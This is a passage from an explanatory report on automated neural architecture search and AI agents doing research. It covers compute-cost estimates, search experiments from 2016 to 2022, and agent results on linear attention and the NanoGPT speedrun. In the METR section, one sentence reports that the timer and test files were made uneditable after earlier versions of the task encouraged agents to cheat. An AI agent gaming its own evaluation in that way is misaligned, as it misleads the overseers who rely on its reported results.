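But this is an argument that training would be cheap once the algorithm is discovered, and an architecture search might not discover it. A search can find only designs in its search space. Byrnes assumes that the missing algorithm is not just another neural network architecture, so a search over the usual parts and connections would never find it. He also thinks it could take up to ten years to go from understanding the algorithm to reliable systems at industrial scale, which doesn't fit the "within months" in the strong form of the claim.

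### A million failed candidates

One argument made online is that training the final system may cost less than finding its design. If existing architectures are inadequate, researchers would have to search over the basic parts of networks, the ways to connect them, and the ways to combine several networks with ordinary software. They might need to build a million full-size candidates that fail, each giving some information about where to look next. The person making the argument did not claim that the search would take this many, and allowed that almost any design with the essential parts and enough compute might work.

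What a million candidates would cost depends on what "full-size" means.

| Size of each candidate | FLOP each | Cost of each | Cost of a million | Number that $500 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 1e24 | $2.2 million | $2.2 trillion | about 220 |
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | $45 million | $45 trillion | 11 |
| A thousand human lifetimes | 1e27 | $2.2 billion | $2.2 quadrillion | less than one |

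*At about 4.5e17 FLOP per dollar.*

A budget of $500 million could pay for a million candidates only if each cost $500 or less. That amount buys 2.2e20 FLOP, enough to train a language model with about 1.4 billion parameters. A brain-like system could fit this budget only if it learned with about 5,000 times less computation than a human brain uses in 32 years. Byrnes expects such a system to need less computation than the brain but does not say how much less.

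The figure of one million is a guess. A search that discarded most designs after small trials would spend much less, if those trials ranked the designs correctly.

### Whether biology is any guide

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects this whole way of estimating. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation more seriously only because they know less about how either one turns computation into intelligence.

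Yudkowsky's historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain does 1e13 operations per second and predicted strong AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Supercomputers passed it before 2010, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that general AI requires less computation as people learn more about how to build it, though nobody can plot how fast the requirement falls. He considers evolution's total computation a predictable overestimate, because the appeal of using that figure is that it requires no knowledge of how to design a mind.

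Yudkowsky's argument is a convincing objection to using evolution's total as a best guess. It has much less force against using the total as an upper limit, because an upper limit is supposed to be too high. Cotra used it mostly as an upper limit, giving about a 90 percent chance that evolution's total or less would be enough. That limit could still be too low if Earth was lucky, a possibility Yudkowsky's argument does not address.

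Events since then have supported Cotra and Yudkowsky on different points. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports that Cotra's combined estimates gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2052. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a quite different method well before then. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that no such change has happened and that AI has improved fairly predictably with more compute.

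But Alexander also finds that Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her assumptions implied improvement of about 30 percent a year, while the measured rate for leading models has been closer to threefold a year. She relied mainly on a study of programs matching AlexNet's results in image recognition, then assumed even slower progress for transformative AI. Yudkowsky was therefore right that growing knowledge would reduce the computing power needed faster than she assumed, even without a new method.

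Faster progress would also shorten the 85-year wait for a search as large as evolution. If the compute needed fell threefold a year while chip performance per dollar kept rising 49 percent a year, the search would cost $500 million in about 23 years, around 2049. But the threefold figure comes from training language models by gradient descent, and there is no evidence that an evolutionary search would improve at that rate.

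## Experiments with automated architecture search, 2016 to 2022

By 2020, when Shah pointed out that spending more on architecture search had so far brought small improvements, researchers had been running such searches on modern neural networks for about three years. Google ran the most expensive ones. Most used two small tests. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and the score is the percentage of test photographs that a network mislabels. Penn Treebank is a collection of newspaper text, and the score is perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the network is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Lower scores are better on both tests.

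The researchers reported how many chips they used and for how many days, but not the dollar costs. The costs below assume $1 per chip-hour, roughly what cloud companies charged for a graphics chip at the time, and could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Four ways to search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network, the controller, to design others. The controller writes a design as a list of choices: the size and number of the filters in each layer, and which earlier layers feed into it. The program then builds that network, trains it for 50 passes through the data and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training. This accuracy, R, is the controller's reward (Zoph and Le actually used its cube). After each batch of designs, the program changes the controller's parameters in proportion to

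(R − b) × gradient of log P(design)

where b is a running average of earlier rewards and P is the probability that the controller gave to that design. Designs that beat the average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 designs on 800 chips. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that it took 28 days, while a survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), reports two weeks. At 28 days, it would have used about 540,000 chip-hours and cost about $540,000, making it the most expensive search described here.

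Despite the money spent, the search did not find a better image classifier than people had already designed. The best network it found had an error rate of 4.47 percent. Zoph and Le reduced this to 3.65 percent by widening every layer by hand, but the best version of DenseNet, a human design, reached 3.46 percent. On Penn Treebank, their search achieved a perplexity of 62.4, beating the previous best of 66.0. Within about a year, though, other researchers had brought the LSTM, a design from 1997, down to 57.3 by training it better.

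Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues simplified the search by having the controller design only two small modules, called cells. People decided how to stack copies of them into a full network. This search took four days on 500 faster chips and cost about $48,000. The researchers then built a larger network from the best cells and trained it on ImageNet. It labeled 82.7 percent of the images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, with 28 percent less computation.

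In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the controller with evolution. Their program starts by training 100 random designs. In each cycle, it picks 25 designs at random, copies the most accurate one, usually changes one connection or operation in the copy, trains the copy and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest design.

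Removing the oldest design instead of the worst guards against lucky scores. Otherwise, a mediocre design that once scored well by chance could stay for the whole search and leave many descendants. With ageing, a design survives only through copies, and each copy has to score well when the program trains it again.

The search trained 20,000 networks in about seven days on 450 chips, for around $76,000. The winner, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet at about the same size as the earlier winner. Real and colleagues raised this to 83.9 percent by enlarging the network to 469 million parameters, without further searching. They also ran evolution, the controller and random search five times each under identical conditions. Evolution improved fastest at the start, the controller caught up, and both beat random search. Evolution and the controller seemed to be approaching the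 same maximum accuracy, so a longer search over the same designs would probably have gained little.

Nearly all the cost of these searches came from training thousands of networks and then discarding their parameters. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this with a method called ENAS, which builds one large network containing every candidate, so that all candidates share parameters. The program first trains the shared parameters on designs that the controller proposes, then holds them fixed and trains the controller on how well its proposals score. It repeats these two steps, and at the end it trains the best of several proposals from scratch. The search took 11.5 hours on one consumer graphics chip and cost about $12. However, the shared parameters are a compromise among the candidates. *Understanding Neural Architecture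 Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing keeps any single design from performing at its best, so the scores may not be a fair guide to how good each design is.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went further and used gradient descent to choose the architecture itself. Instead of picking one operation for each connection, their network at first applies all of them and mixes the results:

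output = Σ wₒ × o(x), where wₒ = e^(αₒ) ÷ Σ e^(α)

Here x is the input, o is one of the candidate operations, and αₒ is an adjustable number that sets how much that operation counts. The program adjusts the α values to reduce error on one half of the data and the ordinary parameters to reduce error on the other half. It then keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch. When Liu and colleagues instead adjusted both sets of numbers on all the data, the error rose from 2.76 percent to 3.56 percent or more. Four one-day searches on a single chip cost about $96.

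| Search or design | Chips and time | Approximate cost | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet (human design, 2016) | none | none | 25.6 million | 3.46% |
| Zoph and Le | 800 for up to 28 days | $540,000 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| Shake-Shake (human design, 2017) | none | none | 26.2 million | 2.56% |
| Zoph and colleagues, large network | 500 for 4 days | $48,000 | 27.6 million | 2.40% |
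| Zoph and colleagues, small network | same search | same search | 3.3 million | 2.65% |
| Real and colleagues, AmoebaNet-B | 450 for 7 days | $76,000 | 2.8 million | 2.55% |
| ENAS | 1 for 11.5 hours | $12 | 4.6 million | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 1 for 4 days | $96 | 3.3 million | 2.76% |

*From Shake-Shake down, all rows use cutout, a training trick that blanks out a random square of each image. AmoebaNet-B came from a variant of the search that produced AmoebaNet-A, and its cost is assumed to be the same.*

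At best, networks found by search had an error rate 0.16 percentage points lower than networks designed by people. Search was more clearly successful at finding small networks that did about as well as large ones, though people could design small networks too. Without cutout, a hand-designed Shake-Shake network with 2.9 million parameters had an error rate of 3.55 percent, compared with 3.41 percent for the small network that Zoph and colleagues found. Adding cutout to their network lowered its error rate by 0.76 points, about five times the difference between the two networks.

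### How much random search achieves

A search can produce a good result because of the program that chooses the designs, the set of designs people let it choose from (the search space), or the way they trained the winner. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two controls for telling these causes apart. Random sampling takes a single design at random, which measures how good the search space is. Random search tests many random designs and keeps the best, which gives a baseline for measuring how much a cleverer program adds.

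Early papers often made random search look weak by giving it very few tries. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 24 random designs on CIFAR-10 and the best of 8 on Penn Treebank. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about the same computing budget as DARTS. They trained each design briefly, dropped all but the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated the process. This let them try more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on Penn Treebank. They also tested random search with shared weights.

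| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 24 or 8 designs | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Most of DARTS's advantage disappeared once random search was given a fair budget. Random search's apparent win on Penn Treebank isn't reliable either, because a second run with different random numbers gave 56.5. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers from leading conferences that introduced new search methods, and found that none had published enough for others to reproduce its search exactly.

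Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested the search space more directly. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets. For each combination, they compared eight designs the method found with eight picked at random from the same space, all trained the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Changing only the training procedure made a difference of more than 3 points.

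These results conflict with what Pham and colleagues had reported for ENAS. Their random pair of cells had an error rate of 6.77 percent and the searched pair 3.54 percent, but they had tried just one random pair. Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between ENAS's designs and random ones on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues also provide some of the evidence Shah and Ofer lacked on how design quality is distributed. They fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space. Accuracy averaged 97.03 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent. If accuracy followed a normal distribution, the best of 214 designs should reach about 97.7 percent, so the upper tail in this space is, if anything, thinner than a normal distribution's. Ofer's argument depends on a long upper tail. But people had built this space from parts they already knew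 to work, which removes most of the bad designs and perhaps the surprisingly good ones too.

The designs performed so similarly that luck affected their ranking. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 of them twice with different random starting points, a pair kept the same order only about three-quarters of the time. Changing the number of stacked cells from 8 to 20 moved some designs by as many as 18 places. DARTS searches with 8 cells and then builds the final network with 20, so the design that does best in its small-scale trials may not be the best at full size.

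### Searches for better language models

Image classifiers are a long way from general AI, and the searches most relevant to the claim tried to improve the transformer instead. In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Le and Liang (2019) ran an evolutionary search on English-to-German translation. They filled the starting population with copies of the transformer and gave more training to candidates that did well early. The resulting design scored a record 29.8 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. A smaller version matched the large original transformer with 37.6 percent fewer parameters.

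Much of this gain did not require an elaborate search. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for an ordinary transformer with a better training procedure and 29.7 for the best randomly chosen variant.

The Evolved Transformer became better known for its supposed cost. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the search would cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million on rented P100 chips. They put its emissions at about 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Their calculation began with the 979 million training steps in the search. Eight P100s took 84 hours to train the large transformer for 300,000 steps, so at that speed the search would take

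979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 = about 274,000 hours

on eight chips. Patterson and colleagues (2021), a group mostly at Google, replied in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the true emissions were 88 times lower. More efficient chips and data centers accounted for a factor of about five. The other factor, about 19, came from the size of the models. The search had run its trials on a small model, and each training step on a small model takes far less computation than one on the large transformer.

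Dividing the original range by 19 gives about $50,000 to $170,000, which agrees well with Strubell and colleagues' second estimate of $44,000 to $147,000 for Google's own chips. The correction is convincing, and it shows how much the price of a search depends on whether small trials are good enough. A company that had to test every candidate at full size could test only about a nineteenth as many on the same budget.

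Results from small trials did not reliably carry over to other codebases or larger models. Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Most brought no meaningful improvement, and most of those that did were either minor or had been developed in that same codebase. The Evolved Transformer ended its main training with slightly more error than the original. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of architecture at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one changed with size. The Evolved Transformer beat the original on practical tasks at small sizes but lost its lead as the models grew.

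The next search by members of the same team did better. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used evolution to rewrite the transformer's program out of basic operations such as adding and multiplying. The search scored each candidate by how well it predicted text after a fixed amount of training time, so a change that slowed each step could still win if the model learned enough more per step. The target was performance after 24 hours on one of Google's TPUv2 chips, with models of about 35 million parameters. Seven hours of training indicated this well enough, and the search dropped weak candidates sooner, so the average trial took 1.1 hours. Testing about 25,000 candidates and retraining the best 100 therefore took around 30,000 chip-hours, or $30,000. Full-length trials would have cost about $600,000.

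Primer, the winning design, reached the same quality as the original architecture of T5, a Google language model, with 4.2 times less training compute at 500 million parameters. In a separate test at 1.9 billion parameters, it used a third of the compute of an ordinary transformer. Most of the gain came from two simple changes. The first squares the output of a function that transformers normally use to turn negative values into zero. The second adds a small filter to the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, so that each position mixes in information from the two before it.

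Primer is the best result for architecture search from the period, and it supports the weak form of the claim. Spending $30,000 to cut later training costs by two-thirds is an excellent bargain if the saving holds for large models. David So and colleagues tested Primer in three codebases, which partly addresses the problem that Narang and colleagues found, and they report that the saving grows with compute. But people had already found other ways to improve the original transformer, so the saving over the best human-designed version would be smaller. One of Primer's changes, a much wider middle layer, helped a great deal at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. Even the full 4.2-fold saving is worth less than 11 months of the recent growth in frontier training compute.

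### What ten times the money bought

No experiment from these years ran one method over one search space at a wide range of budgets, so any estimate of how much extra compute helps is rough. Among the small networks in the CIFAR-10 table, AmoebaNet-B took 3,150 chip-days of search, 6,300 times as much as ENAS at half a chip-day, and its error was 0.34 points lower. That is a reduction of about 0.09 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But when Liu and colleagues retrained two designs from the high-compute searches under the same conditions as their own DARTS design, both did worse than DARTS, which had used less compute.

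The 214 random designs give a second estimate: if their results are normally distributed, going from 100 random draws to 1,000 would improve the expected best by about 0.16 points. The effect is larger on ImageNet. Among networks small enough for phones, the error rate was 26.7 percent for DARTS and 24.3 percent for the best AmoebaNet, an improvement of about 0.8 points for each tenfold increase in search compute. Part of that gain came from size, since the AmoebaNet had about a third more parameters.

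All three estimates fit Shah's expectation of small improvements, but extending them to $500 million is risky. That is nearly a thousand times what Zoph and Le's search cost, and today it buys about 100,000 times as much computation as their search used. Their K40 chips had a peak speed of about 4.3e12 FLOP per second, so at 25 percent utilization the search used around 2e21 FLOP. Each trial averaged about 1.6e17 FLOP, far too little to reveal abilities that appear only in larger models. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also near its maximum, which can hide designs that save a great deal of compute.

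The limits of the search spaces are harder to overcome by spending more. A wider space contains more possible architectures but also far more that fail. In Primer's space, 78 percent of random programs of the same length as the transformer's broke down within five minutes of training, and So and colleagues found it infeasible to search without starting from the transformer. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), a review of the field, likewise concluded that architecture search was infeasible unless people helped design the search space. People had invented the transformer themselves, and none of these searches found a replacement for it.

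## Experiments with AI agents as the searchers, 2025 and 2026

The searches up to 2022 could only combine parts that people had chosen. Since 2025, several research groups have let AI agents choose the designs. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. In these experiments, it gets the code that defines and trains a small network, along with a record of earlier trials. It changes the code, runs the training and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and restores the old code if not, then uses the result to decide what to try next.

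Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, published a minimal version of this loop called autoresearch. According to *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026), the agent edits a single file, each training run lasts five minutes on one chip, and the score is the network's prediction error per byte of text. That allows 12 trials an hour, or about 100 in a night. On an H100 at 25 percent utilization, each trial takes about 7e16 FLOP, roughly half the compute of the average trial in Zoph and Le's 2016 search. At $2 an hour, each trial costs about 17 cents.

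An agent can propose any network it can write as code, including parts that nobody thought to include in a list of options. It has also learned from much of the research literature, so its proposals are much better than random ones, but it may keep returning to ideas from that literature.

The same loop works on other kinds of code. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score them. The company reported that AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used to train its Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A kernel is the low-level code that carries out an operation on a chip, so Gemini's architecture stayed the same. A 1 percent saving on a $500 million training run would be $5 million. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, warns that reports of this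 kind are biased toward successes and rarely show how much human effort the same gain would have taken.

### Searches for a cheaper kind of attention

Most agent-run architecture searches have focused on linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This makes the computation grow only in proportion to the text's length, but the memory loses details that the model may need later.

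Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system that started from a human-designed form of linear attention called DeltaNet. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, drawing on earlier results and on notes from about 100 research papers. A second agent trains the network and repairs faulty code, and a third analyzes the result. ASI-Arch scores each design by

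fitness = ⅓ × (gain in prediction error + gain on tests + a language model's rating)

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, using a function that compresses large gains. A language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance makes up a third of the score.

ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, on 1 billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project used about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, slightly more than the search that produced Primer.

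At the largest size, the best of the five averaged 52.01 percent on 14 tests. DeltaNet scored 51.04 and Mamba2, the best human design in the comparison, scored 51.38. Four of the five beat Mamba2, but on average the five led it by only 0.22 points. The gains over DeltaNet averaged 0.29 points on tests that were not used in the search and 0.77 on the others. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison, so differences of half a point probably mean little.

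The new designs also processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet and used at least 40 percent more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens. If they had instead trained every model for the same amount of time, DeltaNet would have trained on 21 to 48 percent more text than the new designs, and some or all of the new designs' lead might have disappeared.

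The paper's first version attracted a lot of attention by claiming the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery. The evidence was a graph in which the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost in a straight line with the number of trials. This result is weak because a count of designs that pass a fixed standard will rise in a straight line whenever each trial has the same chance of passing, just as repeatedly rolling a die produces sixes at a steady rate. The claim that a huge search would find general AI depends on how good the best design gets. The average fitness of ASI-Arch's top 50 designs rose quickly over the first 400 trials and slowed after about 900. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the compression in their formula and report that prediction error and test results kept improving.

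The retests at larger sizes partly rule out the possibility, raised by skeptical readers, that the winners were ordinary variants with lucky scores. So does an experiment in which the system applied rules learned from its best designs to three other kinds of network. All three improved, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points, and the network with the lowest initial score gained the most. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a similar system that also searches for better training data and training algorithms.

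In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled search with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They set up 16 copies of the model as researchers and gave each background notes from a different field, such as streaming algorithms or dynamical systems. The copies shared their results but also kept private notes. The team used a formula to choose which copy would propose the next design. It favored copies whose recent proposals had beaten the best design so far, but still gave the others a turn.

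Over 80 rounds, Liu and colleagues trained 63 designs with 150 million parameters each. They gave every design the same amount of compute, so a design that needed more compute per token was trained on fewer tokens. They also rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the human-designed baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. These rules prevent the problem with ASI-Arch's comparison.

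The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, smaller memory that provides the same background information whatever the model is looking up. Four of the researcher copies contributed to it. One updated the main memory before the smaller one, which improved word prediction but made retrieval worse. Another saw that result and reversed the order.

Each trial took about 6 × 150 million × 15 billion FLOP, or 1.35e19. At the rate in the worked example, that costs about $30, and all 63 trials cost about $1,900, not counting the charges for GPT-6 Astra. Retesting a single winning design at 1.3 billion parameters took about 7.8e20 FLOP, or $1,700, which is nearly as much as all the trials.

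### Searches that stall

Liu and colleagues also repeated the search with parts of their system removed. Without the background notes, the agents found their best design in round 22 and did not improve on it in the remaining 58 rounds. It scored 0.54, with the baseline set at 0, while the full team's best design scored 1.04 and came in round 68. The best score was 0.56 without the private notes and 0.76 when every researcher had equal turns. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so luck may explain some of these differences. Still, the stalled run suggests that more rounds help little if the agents keep pursuing similar ideas.

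Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, found a similar plateau. They had one agent improve an unusual image classifier over about ten weeks and 2,400 chip-hours. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time. One early idea produced about 80 percent of the total gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The agent then tried dozens of ideas with little success. Progress resumed around the time people gave it access to research papers, but they changed other things at the same time, so the papers may not have been the cause. The final design was usable on ImageNet but below the state of the art.

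Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the rule of keeping only changes that raise the score. That rule makes the search local, and the agent got stuck, at a cost of a few thousand dollars, in the kind of dead end that Shah and Ofer argued about. Human researchers avoid some dead ends by pursuing an unpromising idea for a while, and agents could do the same under a different rule.

Evolutionary search, an older method, can also improve a language model's designs. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 design a network for each of 17 small tasks, testing up to 160 candidates. The model then divided its best design into replaceable parts and wrote several alternatives for each, and an evolutionary program tested up to 160 combinations. The full method beat the best published result on 11 tasks. On one image task, the evolutionary search reduced the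 error rate of the model's design from 45.08 to 38.71 percent, but it brought no improvement on two other tasks.

In the ablation experiments, the language model improved its designs quickly and then reached a plateau, after which the evolutionary search still made progress. A language model is good at inventing parts but doesn't systematically test how they work together. An evolutionary program does this testing once someone has listed the parts it can use.

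| Search | Designs tested | Size of each trial | Baseline | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (ASI-Arch) | 1,773 | 20 million parameters | DeltaNet | $40,000, including larger tests |
| Liu and colleagues | 63 | 150 million parameters | Gated DeltaNet-2 | $1,900, without larger tests |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | about 100 | small image classifiers | a weak early version | $4,800 |
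| Jeong and colleagues | up to 320 per task | up to one hour on a consumer chip | best published designs | a few hundred dollars per task |

*Costs assume $2 per chip-hour and leave out charges for the language models.*

All four searches beat the designs they started from, but that is a fairly low standard. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents improved on 105 published AI models by nearly 10 percent on average, in about five hours each. Many published models evidently have easy improvements left. A better test is whether agents can improve something that skilled people have spent years improving.

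### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. They may change the architecture, the training procedure or the low-level code. Every record comes with its code and an explanation, so readers can see where each gain came from.

In April 2026, an author at METR, helped by a coding agent, classified all 77 speedrun records set since May 2024 by the origin of the main idea. Imported ideas came directly from a paper or software library, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun. Together, the records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

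| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7-fold | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0-fold | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6-fold | 14% |

The speedups multiply, and their product differs slightly from 31 because of rounding. The last column shows the logarithm of each speedup divided by the logarithm of the product, so equal percentage gains count equally.

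Most of the ideas were imported because the first contributors had much to catch up on. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That invention was Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters). Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. But most gains needed no deep insight. METR attributes about 21-fold of the speedup to shallow or moderately difficult ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library, which alone made training 30 percent faster.

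This favors agents, which can draw on a broad knowledge of the literature and test many small changes. It also suggests that much of a search's early progress will come from existing ideas, and that progress will slow once those run out.

Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. The agents improved two kernels, reorganized how the chips divided the work, and adjusted the training schedule. One agent also noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but most of the recent human records weren't either. Nobody disclosed how much the agents had spent, how often they had failed, or how much their human partners had helped, so the records can't show whether agents were good value.

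### What a 1 percent gain costs

In July 2026, METR measured the cost directly. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. The definition assumes that an agent's progress slows more quickly than people's. An agent that kept pace with people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

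METR first estimated what people cost. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8 percent in total, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. A language model estimated the effort behind the other records from their code, and METR raised its estimates by 58 percent to match what the two contributors had reported. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. If the agent's percentage gain at budget H is g(H), the expenditure horizon is the budget at which

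g(H) = H ÷ $2,500

METR then had six models start from record 78, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the language model's charges and the rent for 32 H100s. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. At that level of spending, it and people would each have gained about 1.3 percent. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5 percent by the end of its run, while people would be expected to gain about 4 percent with $10,000.

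The time needed to reach the target varies between identical runs, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that look better by luck. METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, then reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times itself. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns. METR also kept the timer and the final test in files that the agents could not edit, after earlier versions of the task had encouraged cheating.

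The models' memory of known improvements could also have inflated the results. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, agents used improvements that people had found later, and one model openly recalled them. METR left out those runs. When asked, none of the models could name any record after number 78.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the improvements found by the two best models. About 70 percent of the ideas were good enough to accept, but they accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the speedup. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and rejected several changes that worked only for this exact target.

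The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1 percent gain costs people. At $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The true cost is probably above $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out the work behind published papers and the time people spend thinking about the problem in general, which for one contributor came to around 500 hours in a year. METR also ignored the cost of chips for people. One of the two contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

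For the agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would reduce this a lot but would probably not increase the largest gain the agents could reach. The comparison also doesn't cover people and agents working together, which could be better than either alone.

### Results with newer models

Models have improved since METR's runs, and the AI company Prime Intellect has tested many of the newer ones. Its experiments use a version of the speedrun that fixes the architecture and lets agents change only the optimizer, the starting parameters and the training schedule. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. These experiments therefore test agents' skill at research by trial and error, but not at finding architectures.

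Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments using 14,000 chip-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. But it built on methods that people were publishing during the same weeks, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents. In one part of the experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

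In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
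| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test. Its run used about 1,670 chip-hours, which would cost around $5,000 at $3 an hour for an H200. Part of its lead came from running longer, but it was also ahead after one day.

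To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random numbers it could not choose. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. This rule guards against lucky records, but luck can still affect the ranking of models, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day and Prime Intellect extended only the most promising run for each model.

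Most models found similar ideas, and the best ones tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. Grok 4.5, by contrast, twice abandoned a useful method because of errors in its own code. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

Prime Intellect's results look much better for agents than METR's, partly because the starting points differ. METR's agents began close to the human record, while Prime Intellect's began well behind it and could make progress by finding improvements people had already found. Opus 4.8 was used in both tests and cut the number of steps by 8 percent in one and the training time by 1.5 percent in the other. An agent that can catch up quickly is useful, but the strong form of the claim requires a search to go far beyond what people have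 found.

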